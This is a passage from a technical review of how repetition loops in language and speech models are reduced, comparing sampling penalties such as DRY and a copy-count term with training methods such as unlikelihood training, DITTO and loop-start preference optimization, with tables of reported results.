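2. For each token that followed such a place, it records the length n of the longest match.
3. If n is at least a, it subtracts $\lambda b^{\,n-a}$ from that token's logit.

The usual settings are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the mat and then the cat sat on", with one token per word. The last four words match the opening, where "the" came next, so the penalty lowers the logit of "the" by 0.8 × 1.75², or 2.45. If the sampler still picks "the", the match grows to five tokens and the penalty on "mat" is 4.29.

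DRY subtracts 0.8 × 1.75⁴, or about 7.5, from the logit of a token that would extend a six-token match, and about 23 for an eight-token match. Subtracting 7.5 lowers a loop token's probability from 0.99 to about 0.05, provided the other candidates have no penalty. Most tokens at most steps extend no match, so DRY doesn't penalize them. A comma that has appeared 300 times is penalized only if it would continue a repeated sequence.

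Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using prompts that included long chats, tables and exact copying. They measured the suffix-extension rate, the share of steps at which the new token continued a repeated sequence of at least a given length. The last column comes from the separate test on Llama-3-70B.

| Method | Extends 4 or more tokens | Extends 8 or more tokens | GSM8K, 70B model |
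|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.124 | 0.069 | 92.1% |
| Presence | 0.112 | 0.064 | – |
| Frequency | 0.097 | 0.056 | – |
| Multiplicative | 0.083 | 0.047 | 88.4% |
| n-gram blocking | 0.043 | 0.000 | 81.2% |
| Placebo | 0.121 | 0.069 | – |
| DRY | 0.065 | 0.013 | 92.0% |

DRY cut the rate from 0.124 to 0.065, more than any other method except blocking. The placebo intervened as often as DRY but penalized random tokens, and it had almost no effect. That rules out random disturbance as the explanation, though the placebo may be a weak control. If the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, most of them already had almost no chance of being selected.

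The rate also measures exactly what DRY penalizes. DRY did less well on the number of tokens before the first loop, which averaged 107 with DRY, 100 without a penalty and 137 with the multiplicative penalty. This fits its design, since DRY penalizes the start of a repetition weakly and its continuation strongly.

When human readers judged how well outputs from the 7-billion-parameter model avoided loops, they preferred DRY to no penalty in 48% of comparisons and no penalty to DRY in 7%. They also preferred DRY's formatting to that of a multiplicative penalty in 64% of comparisons, and the reverse in 8%.

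The main experiment could not test whether DRY breaks loops, because it used pure sampling and stopped after 256 tokens. In a smaller test with temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, DRY reduced the rate from 0.136 to 0.079, so the effect carries over to truncated sampling. However, short passages are weak evidence about loops that would last for thousands of tokens.

### DRY's blind spot

DRY protects formatting by stopping its matching at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, and by never penalizing these tokens. Without these sequence breakers, it would discourage the speaker labels in a dialogue or the field names in a table. When Weidmann and colleagues removed them, DRY penalized a required formatting token at 28.4% of steps, up from 1.2%.

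The breakers also limit the penalty. Chen and Wang show that if the longest run between breakers contains g tokens, a match can be at most g − 1 tokens long. With the usual settings, this caps the penalty on the loop at 0.8 × 1.75^(g−3), and the penalty is zero when g is 2. A loop of short JSON fields may have a breaker every few tokens, so DRY's penalty is the same after the fiftieth copy as after the second.

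To test this, they inserted a colon at regular intervals into sentences and repeated each sentence up to 60 times. The last column shows how many of the sentences that top-p 0.9 locked stayed locked after they added DRY, across all eleven models:

| Tokens between colons | Highest penalty, in logits | Still locked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 61% |
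| 8 | 13.1 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 123 | 0% |

DRY opened all 2,843 locks when semicolons, which are not breakers, were inserted instead of colons. The colons therefore caused the failure, not the extra punctuation alone.

The same pattern appeared when the models wrote freely. Across four sets of outputs, DRY reduced loops from 233 to 109, and every remaining loop had at most seven tokens between breakers. Loops with at most five tokens between breakers increased from 70 to 83, so DRY seemed to create some of them, perhaps by pushing the text out of one loop and into another that it could not break.

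Structured text contains more breakers than prose, and it also loops more often. With the recommended settings and no penalty, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and no prose outputs, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of structured outputs and 7% of prose outputs.

### Counting the copies

Chen and Wang close the gap by counting how often a continuation has occurred. Their count term looks for earlier places where the same 24 tokens, breakers included, came before the same next token. If it finds c of them, with c at least 2, it subtracts

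$$0.8 \times 3^{\,c-2}$$

from that token's logit. Two earlier occurrences cost 0.8 logits, four cost 7.2 and six cost 64.8. The largest deduction that any lock in their measurements required was 37.6, so six would have been enough for all of them. In a ten-token loop, the count reaches six after about nine copies, because the first few copies only build up the 24 matching tokens.

The count term still has a ceiling in practice, since it searches only the last 4,096 tokens. But its penalty grows so quickly that it can overcome even that 37.6-logit preference in loops of up to 678 tokens per copy. When Chen and Wang combined it with DRY, the sampler applied whichever penalty was larger. They generated 1,800 structured outputs with each method, 360 from each of five models:

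| Method | Outputs with a loop | Outputs still looping at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY with the count term | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

Loops could still begin when the count term was used, but they ended after a median of five or six copies in the two models where Chen and Wang measured this. Some gave way to looser repetition. In Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs with no exact loop but mostly near-identical lines rose from 8.9% with DRY to 12.2% with the count term. The share of outputs with either kind of repetition still fell from 21.1% to 14.4%. Generation was about 5% slower with the count term than with DRY.

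### The effect on reasoning

Weidmann and colleagues concluded that DRY is safe to leave on by default, because Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% on GSM8K without it and 92.0% with it. Chen and Wang found substantial losses in two smaller models. They also tested MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems:

| Model and test | No penalty | DRY | DRY with the count term | Count term alone, change from no penalty |
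|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% | −1.0 points |

DRY lowered scores by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Mathematical working often repeats an expression from one line to the next, and DRY begins to penalize this after a match of two tokens. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. In many of the other failures on MATH-500, the output ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. The count term alone avoids most of this damage because it doesn't penalize short matches or the first few copies.

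One difference between the two studies is that Weidmann and colleagues had DRY search back 1,024 tokens, while Chen and Wang used 4,096. When Chen and Wang reduced the range to 1,024, Qwen3-4B recovered 5.0 points on MATH-500 but remained 9.2 points below its score without a penalty. The shorter range made no clear difference for Llama-3.1-8B.

Harder problems cannot fully explain the disagreement either, because Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.1 points on GSM8K itself. A larger model may assign the correct expression enough probability to sample it despite the penalty, but neither study tested small and large models under the same conditions. The 70-billion-parameter model's result is therefore weak support for leaving DRY on in smaller models, especially when they write long chains of reasoning.

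### Requested repetition and structured data

Penalties do the most harm when a user wants repetition. Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that the LZ penalty may interfere with a request to repeat the letter "a" 100 times. Chen and Wang tested DRY on twelve tasks, such as copying a sentence eight times or writing the same chorus after every verse. Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 91% of attempts and Llama-3.1-8B in 95%. With DRY, the figures were 12% and 10%, and adding the count term did not change them. Qwen3-4B could still write choruses, whose short lines end in newlines and therefore avoid DRY's penalty.

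Weidmann and colleagues also tested DRY on copying prompts and reported that it reduced unwanted repetition there. But the suffix-extension rate counts a correct copy as repetition, so a lower rate on these prompts may partly reflect failures to copy.

In a stricter test with sixteen tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 126 of 160 attempts without a penalty, 29 with DRY and 76 with the count term alone. Using the count term alone therefore avoided about half of the loss seen with DRY. It did worse than DRY on tasks that repeated blocks of short lines, because it also penalizes newlines and other breakers.

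A penalty's effect on JSON validity depends on whether loops or the penalty itself cause more errors. On three prompts that often led to loops, DRY raised the share of valid outputs from 27% to 31% in Qwen3-4B and from 13% to 27% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing DRY's sequence breakers eliminated the loops but reduced validity to 18% and 11%, respectively. Each percentage comes from only 45 outputs, so a single output changes it by about two points.

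Chen and Wang also set 24 tasks with known answers, in JSON and two table formats, on which the models rarely looped, so DRY had little to fix. They scored answers by F1, which counts both wrong and missing records against the model. DRY lowered the score from 31.3% to 18.6% in Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 24.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. With the count term alone, the models scored 26.5% and 26.8%, though only Qwen3-4B's improvement over DRY was larger than chance could easily explain. On ten tasks that required the same long note in every record, both models scored zero with DRY. Later copies of the note contained extra spaces, which avoided the penalty by breaking the match but made the records wrong.

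## Can training remove the tendency to loop?

Training can make loops much rarer, but no method has eliminated them in every model. In tests that use low temperatures to provoke loops, the newest methods cut them from about 14% of answers to 1%. Most of these methods expose a model to repetition during training and lower the probability of the repeated tokens.

### Why change the model?

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues argued in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) that a better sampler does not remove a model's tendency to repeat, because the model's probabilities stay the same. Their model favored repetition even when it was predicting the next token in human text, with no sampler involved. Its most probable next token had already appeared in the previous 128 tokens 62% of the time, while the token that actually came next had appeared there 49% of the time.

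Randomness also reduces output quality in tasks with few acceptable answers. Translation systems usually use beam search instead of sampling, and Lin, Han and Joty (2021) found in *Straight to the Gradient* that sampling produced poor summaries. A model that rarely loops at low temperature could avoid this trade-off.

### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared:

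$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log P(x_t) - \alpha\sum_{c \in C_t}\log\left(1-P(c)\right)$$

The set $C_t$ contains every earlier token in the passage except the correct next one, so the loss does not penalize a repetition when it is correct. In the four-token example, suppose that A has already appeared and B is correct. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. With α = 1, the penalty on A's probability of 0.55 adds −ln 0.45, or 0.80. Training then pushes A's logit down twice as hard as it would with the ordinary loss alone.

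This version of the method trains only on human text, which contains few loops. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second version that trains on the model's own output. The model generates 100 tokens by greedy decoding, and the loss penalizes every token that belongs to a repeated sequence. Training with this version took only 1,500 updates, about half of which used the original loss.

The table shows the share of duplicate four-token sequences in continuations of Wikipedia articles:

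| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Training on the model's own mistakes worked better than training on human text, and it did not raise perplexity. It also reduced duplicates in GPT-2 from 50.6% to 4.2%.

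Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the ordinary one in 82% of comparisons. Both models used beam search, which makes the ordinary model loop, so this comparison favored the penalized model. When the ordinary model used top-p 0.9 instead, crowdworkers preferred the penalized model in only 59% of comparisons, which could be chance. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

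### ScaleGrad

Lin and colleagues designed ScaleGrad to encourage new tokens more directly. During training, it multiplies the probability of every token that has not yet appeared by a factor γ less than 1, rescales the distribution, and computes the ordinary loss from the result. The model has to give new tokens a higher probability to make up for the reduction. Generation uses the model's probabilities without this adjustment.

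With γ = 0.2 and A already used, the four probabilities change from 0.55 (A), 0.25 (B), 0.12 and 0.08 to 0.86, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03. If B is correct, the upward push on its logit grows from 0.75 to 0.92, and the downward push on A's logit grows from 0.55 to 0.86. If A is correct, the upward push on its logit shrinks from 0.45 to 0.14, so with ScaleGrad the model also learns less from necessary repetition, such as a recurring name.

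In a test on Wikipedia text, ScaleGrad reduced the share of repeated word pairs from 50.0% to 21.5%, while unlikelihood training on human text reduced it to 36.3%. The share in human text was 9.6%. Perplexity rose from 13.2 to 14.2 with ScaleGrad and to 16.1 with unlikelihood training.

Lin and colleagues also argued that unlikelihood training can lower the probability of the correct token when a repeated token is very probable. Their argument assumes that training works by shrinking the gradient, when it actually follows the gradient's direction. In the earlier example, unlikelihood training pushes up the logit of B, the correct token, by 1.06 instead of 0.75. The higher perplexity is better evidence that unlikelihood training has a drawback.

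### DITTO

Neither unlikelihood training nor ScaleGrad removes the feedback that sustains a loop. When Xu and colleagues gave models trained with either method a context of repeated sentences, the probability of another copy still rose with almost every repetition. They designed DITTO to reverse that rise.

DITTO takes a random sentence from the training text and repeats it until it fills the model's context. For each token after the first copy, the loss is

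$$\mathcal{L}_{n,l} = -\log\left(1-\left|P_{n,l}-\lambda P_{n-1,l}\right|\right)$$

where $P_{n,l}$ is the probability of the sentence's l-th token after n complete copies. Training treats the previous copy's probability as fixed and adjusts only the current one.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.6 in the previous copy and has 0.8 in this one. With a decay factor λ of 0.5, the target is 0.3. The difference of 0.5 gives a loss of −ln(1 − 0.5), or 0.69, and training pushes the probability down. If it fell to 0.1, the difference would be 0.2 and the loss −ln(1 − 0.2), or 0.22, and training would push it back up toward 0.3. A model that met every target would give the token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075 in successive copies.

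Xu and colleagues alternated this loss with ordinary training for 10,000 steps. They compared the methods by the share of duplicate four-token sequences and by MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing:

| Training | Duplicates, greedy | Duplicates, top-p 0.9 | MAUVE, greedy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 1.40% | 0.34 | 25.7 |
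| Unlikelihood, human text | 28.3% | 0.47% | 0.57 | 27.0 |
| Unlikelihood, both penalties | 7.6% | 0.08% | 0.48 | 26.0 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 0.40% | 0.74 | 25.8 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 0.98% | 0.77 | 24.3 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 1.10% | – | – |

DITTO was the only method that improved perplexity. Unlikelihood training with both penalties left the fewest duplicates, but its text often had little to do with the opening. DITTO, which trains only on whole sentences, cut the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.9% under greedy decoding. Much of the remaining repetition was therefore probably phrases repeated in otherwise different sentences.

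Switching the ordinary model from greedy decoding to top-p 0.9 reduced duplicates more than any of the training methods did under greedy decoding. With top-p, models trained with unlikelihood or ScaleGrad repeated themselves less than people do, while DITTO came close to the human level. Readers preferred DITTO's text to the ordinary model's in 84% of comparisons under greedy decoding and 65% with top-p.

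The best decay factor λ depends on the task. For news summaries, 0.9 worked better than 0.5. A model that has learned to halve a sentence's probability each time it repeats might also have trouble writing the same chorus five times when asked, and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia articles would not detect this problem.

### Contrastive training and contrastive search

Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, proposed a different cause. They suspected that the model repeated tokens because its vectors for the tokens in a sentence were so similar. In the smallest GPT-2, these vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical directions.

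Their training method, SimCTG, adds a loss for each pair of tokens whose vectors are too similar:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \rho - 1 + s_{ij}\right)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity and ρ is a chosen margin. With ρ = 0.5, a pair with similarity 0.95 adds 0.45 to the loss, and a pair with similarity 0.5 or below adds nothing.

They paired this with a new decoding method, contrastive search. It considers the k most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

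$$(1-\alpha)\,P(v) - \alpha \max_j s(v, x_j)$$

so it penalizes a token whose vector resembles that of any earlier token. With α = 0.6, a loop token with a probability of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.21. A rival with a probability of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.30 scores −0.16 and wins. If the rival's similarity were also 0.95, it would score −0.55 and lose, so the penalty works only when the model's vectors differ enough.

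Contrastive search can break a loop even when the model is almost certain of the next token. At α = 0.6, it will choose a token with almost no probability over the loop token if the similarity to the earlier text is more than 0.67 lower. A penalty capped at a few logits cannot do this. The drawback is that contrastive search may select a very improbable token.

The results for the smallest GPT-2 show how much each part contributed. These are the shares of duplicate four-token sequences:

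| Training | Greedy decoding | Contrastive search | Top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 32.4% | 0.43% |
| Unlikelihood | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.42% |
| SimCTG | 60.2% | 0.31% | 0.37% |

SimCTG hardly reduced loops in greedy decoding, so it did not remove the model's tendency to repeat itself. It did make contrastive search effective, and readers rated text produced by the two together higher than top-p text for coherence (3.25 against 2.96 out of 5) and fluency (3.57 against 3.34).

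Later evidence showed that similar vectors cannot be the general cause of loops. In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, Su and Collier (2022) measured 38 models in 16 languages and found strongly similar vectors only in the two smallest English GPT-2 models. GPT-2 Large did not have them, yet it loops in most of its greedy outputs. Contrastive search also worked on GPT-2 Large without extra training, raising a measure of variety from 5% under greedy decoding to 93%, close to the 94% that top-p 0.95 achieved.

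### Entering a loop and staying in it

The experiments with unlikelihood, ScaleGrad, DITTO and SimCTG mainly used small models and Wikipedia text. In 2026, Lee and colleagues retested three of these methods on pruned Llama models, which loop more often because parts of them have been removed. The usual way to repair a pruned model is to distill the original model into it.

Lee and colleagues treat entering a loop and staying in it as separate problems. A pruned model has less capacity, so it may assign more probability to tokens that were unlikely under the original model, and some of these may start loops. It may also concentrate probability on one token where the original split it almost evenly among several good ones, which makes a loop harder to leave.

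Their first method, FOCUS, changes the distillation loss by giving each token v a weight based on its probability q(v) under the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_v w(v)\,q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad w(v) = q(v)^\beta + (1-q(v))^\gamma$$

In this formula, p(v) is the pruned model's probability. With exponents above 1, the weight is close to 1 for tokens whose probability under the original model is near 0 or 1, and lower in between. FOCUS increased the average number of tokens in the top-p 0.9 set from 149 to 202. When the researchers repeated a sentence in the context, the model's probability of continuing it also rose more slowly.

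RePAIR, the second method, trains on pairs of continuations. The researchers find an output in which the pruned model looped, cut it just before the first repetition, and let the original model continue from there. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ m + \ell^{+} - \ell^{-}\right)$$

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average values of −log P for the good and the looping continuation. It reaches zero when the good continuation is ahead by the margin m. About 4,000 pairs worked nearly as well as 12,000.

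The table shows the share of outputs in which one repeated phrase made up more than 30% of the text. The model was Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of its width removed, and it sampled with top-p 0.9:

| Training | Dominated by repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3% | 21.7 |
| With unlikelihood | 5.4% | 21.7 |
| With ScaleGrad | 7.8% | 21.7 |
| With DITTO | 5.3% | 22.1 |
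| With RePAIR | 2.2% | 22.1 |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 22.3 |
| FOCUS with DITTO | 0.5% | 22.9 |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.6% | 23.1 |

The older methods helped little or not at all, although DITTO worked as well as RePAIR when combined with FOCUS. Less repetition did not always mean better text. A language model acting as judge rated FOCUS better than ordinary distillation in 40.1% of comparisons and worse in 40.1%. Adding RePAIR to FOCUS gave a small advantage, with 41.4% of comparisons won and 36.0% lost.

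### Training reasoning models not to loop

Pipis and colleagues note that severe looping returned with reasoning models after instruction tuning had made it less common. Some developers now train against it directly. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) describes a small reasoning model that looped on 15.0% of test prompts after training on worked examples. The company then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one complete answer over another. Whenever one of the model's six attempts at a prompt looped, the company used that attempt as the rejected answer. This reduced looping to 4.3%.

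Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, reduced them further to 0.4%. Early in this stage, the company subtracted a penalty for repeated sequences from the reward. Such a penalty can be essential because reinforcement learning may itself cause loops. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) reports an extreme case in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to fill its 1,024-token limit with repetition. Its average accuracy on medical questions was 13.3% without the penalty and 55.6% with it. Qwen2.5 models did not need the penalty. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) also found that training was more stable with a penalty, which was larger when repetition began earlier.

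A DPO pair covers thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the loop. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes a method that trains only the token where a loop begins. It works as follows:

1. The model answers difficult prompts at low temperature, and a program looks for text that repeats at least four times in a row.
2. The first token of the first repetition becomes the rejected token.
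3. Up to 20 other tokens that the model considered plausible at that point become the chosen ones.
4. Training raises the chosen tokens above the rejected token while keeping the rest of the vocabulary nearly unchanged.

*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centered language models, gives the loss for the last step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \ln\left(1+e^{\,2-(u_c-u_r)}\right)$$

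Here $u_r$ is the rejected token's logit, $u_c$ is the logit of a chosen token, and C is the set of chosen tokens. The weight $w_c$ is 1 until $u_c$ equals $u_r$, then shrinks to 0 as $u_c - u_r$ grows to 2. A second term penalizes changes to other logits.

Training stops early, when an average of 35% of the chosen tokens have become more probable than the rejected one. That can be enough, because greedy decoding avoids the loop if even one alternative is more probable than the rejected token. Liquid AI found that longer training often created new loops. The company also limited how often common loop-starting words such as "Wait" and "So" appeared as rejected tokens, because suppressing them too strongly harmed reasoning.

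The method reduced loops from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. The Jais 3 team applied it to six models and tested each on 3,061 new prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

| Jais 3 model | Before | After training on loop starts | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
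| 3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

After training, these models avoided most loops without a special sampler. The test used only light truncation (top-k 50 and min-p 0.01) and lower temperatures than the team recommends for normal use. Before training, the 7B model looped on 18.8% of prompts at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. Afterward, it looped on between 1.1% and 1.9% of prompts at all three temperatures tested.

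The test prompts came from the same public collections as the training prompts, and the same program detected loops in both. The results are therefore weaker evidence about other kinds of prompt, or about text that repeats an idea in different words. The method also trains the model only on the start of a loop, so a loop that begins may be as hard to leave as before.

Liquid AI reports that benchmark scores rose because the models reached answers they could already produce. Once loops were rare, both of its test models scored best near greedy decoding and worse near a temperature of 1. The usual advice to run reasoning models at higher temperatures may therefore exist in large part because of loops. But the training does not teach missing skills. If a model loops because it can't identify the next step, as Pipis and colleagues propose, making the easy step less likely may only lead it to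 guess among the hard ones.

Changing the model is not always necessary. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that DPO fixed all three kinds of repetition in a production system, and that beam search did too, as long as it used early stopping. Beam search loops heavily in open-ended writing, so whether it can replace training probably depends on the task.

### Rewarding speech models for accuracy

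For speech, researchers have mainly trained models to say the right words instead of targeting loops. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model speaks the same text several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) uses a reward based on the word error rate (WER):

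$$R = e^{-k\,\mathrm{WER}}$$

With k = 5, for example, a perfect transcript scores 1 and one with a 10% error rate scores 0.61. Skipped and repeated words both count as errors. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) combines the character error rate with the speech recognizer's confidence in its transcript.

A model can increase such a reward by speaking slowly, which makes its words easier to recognize. To prevent this, *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) adds a penalty based on the median length of the attempts. If the median is 200 codes, an attempt with 250 loses 0.25 and one that continues in silence to 1,000 loses 4, so the penalty also discourages endless silence.

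A reward based on speech recognition may be wrong when a text contains repeated words. TTS-1 uses Whisper large-v3, which missed most repeated words in Borodin and colleagues' trials. A model that spoke every repetition correctly could therefore receive a lower reward than one that left some out.

Scoring a whole utterance also makes it hard to tell which codes caused an error. One skipped word affects only a small share of the codes, but the score applies to all of them. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) trains only on the faulty segments. *M5-TTS* (2026) finds the wrong characters in each of eight attempts and applies the correction to the matching stretches of codes. It also rewards appropriate pauses.

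*GROW* (2026) reports that its training method lowered the word error rate by an average of 0.46 percentage points on three test sets, compared with 0.27 for GRPO. The model generates continuous sound representations instead of codes, so it has no repeated codes to count and needed no repetition-aware sampling. In a model that generates codes, a lower error rate would not show that the model could do without the redraw. Testing that would require running the same model with a small top-p and no redraw, both before and after training.
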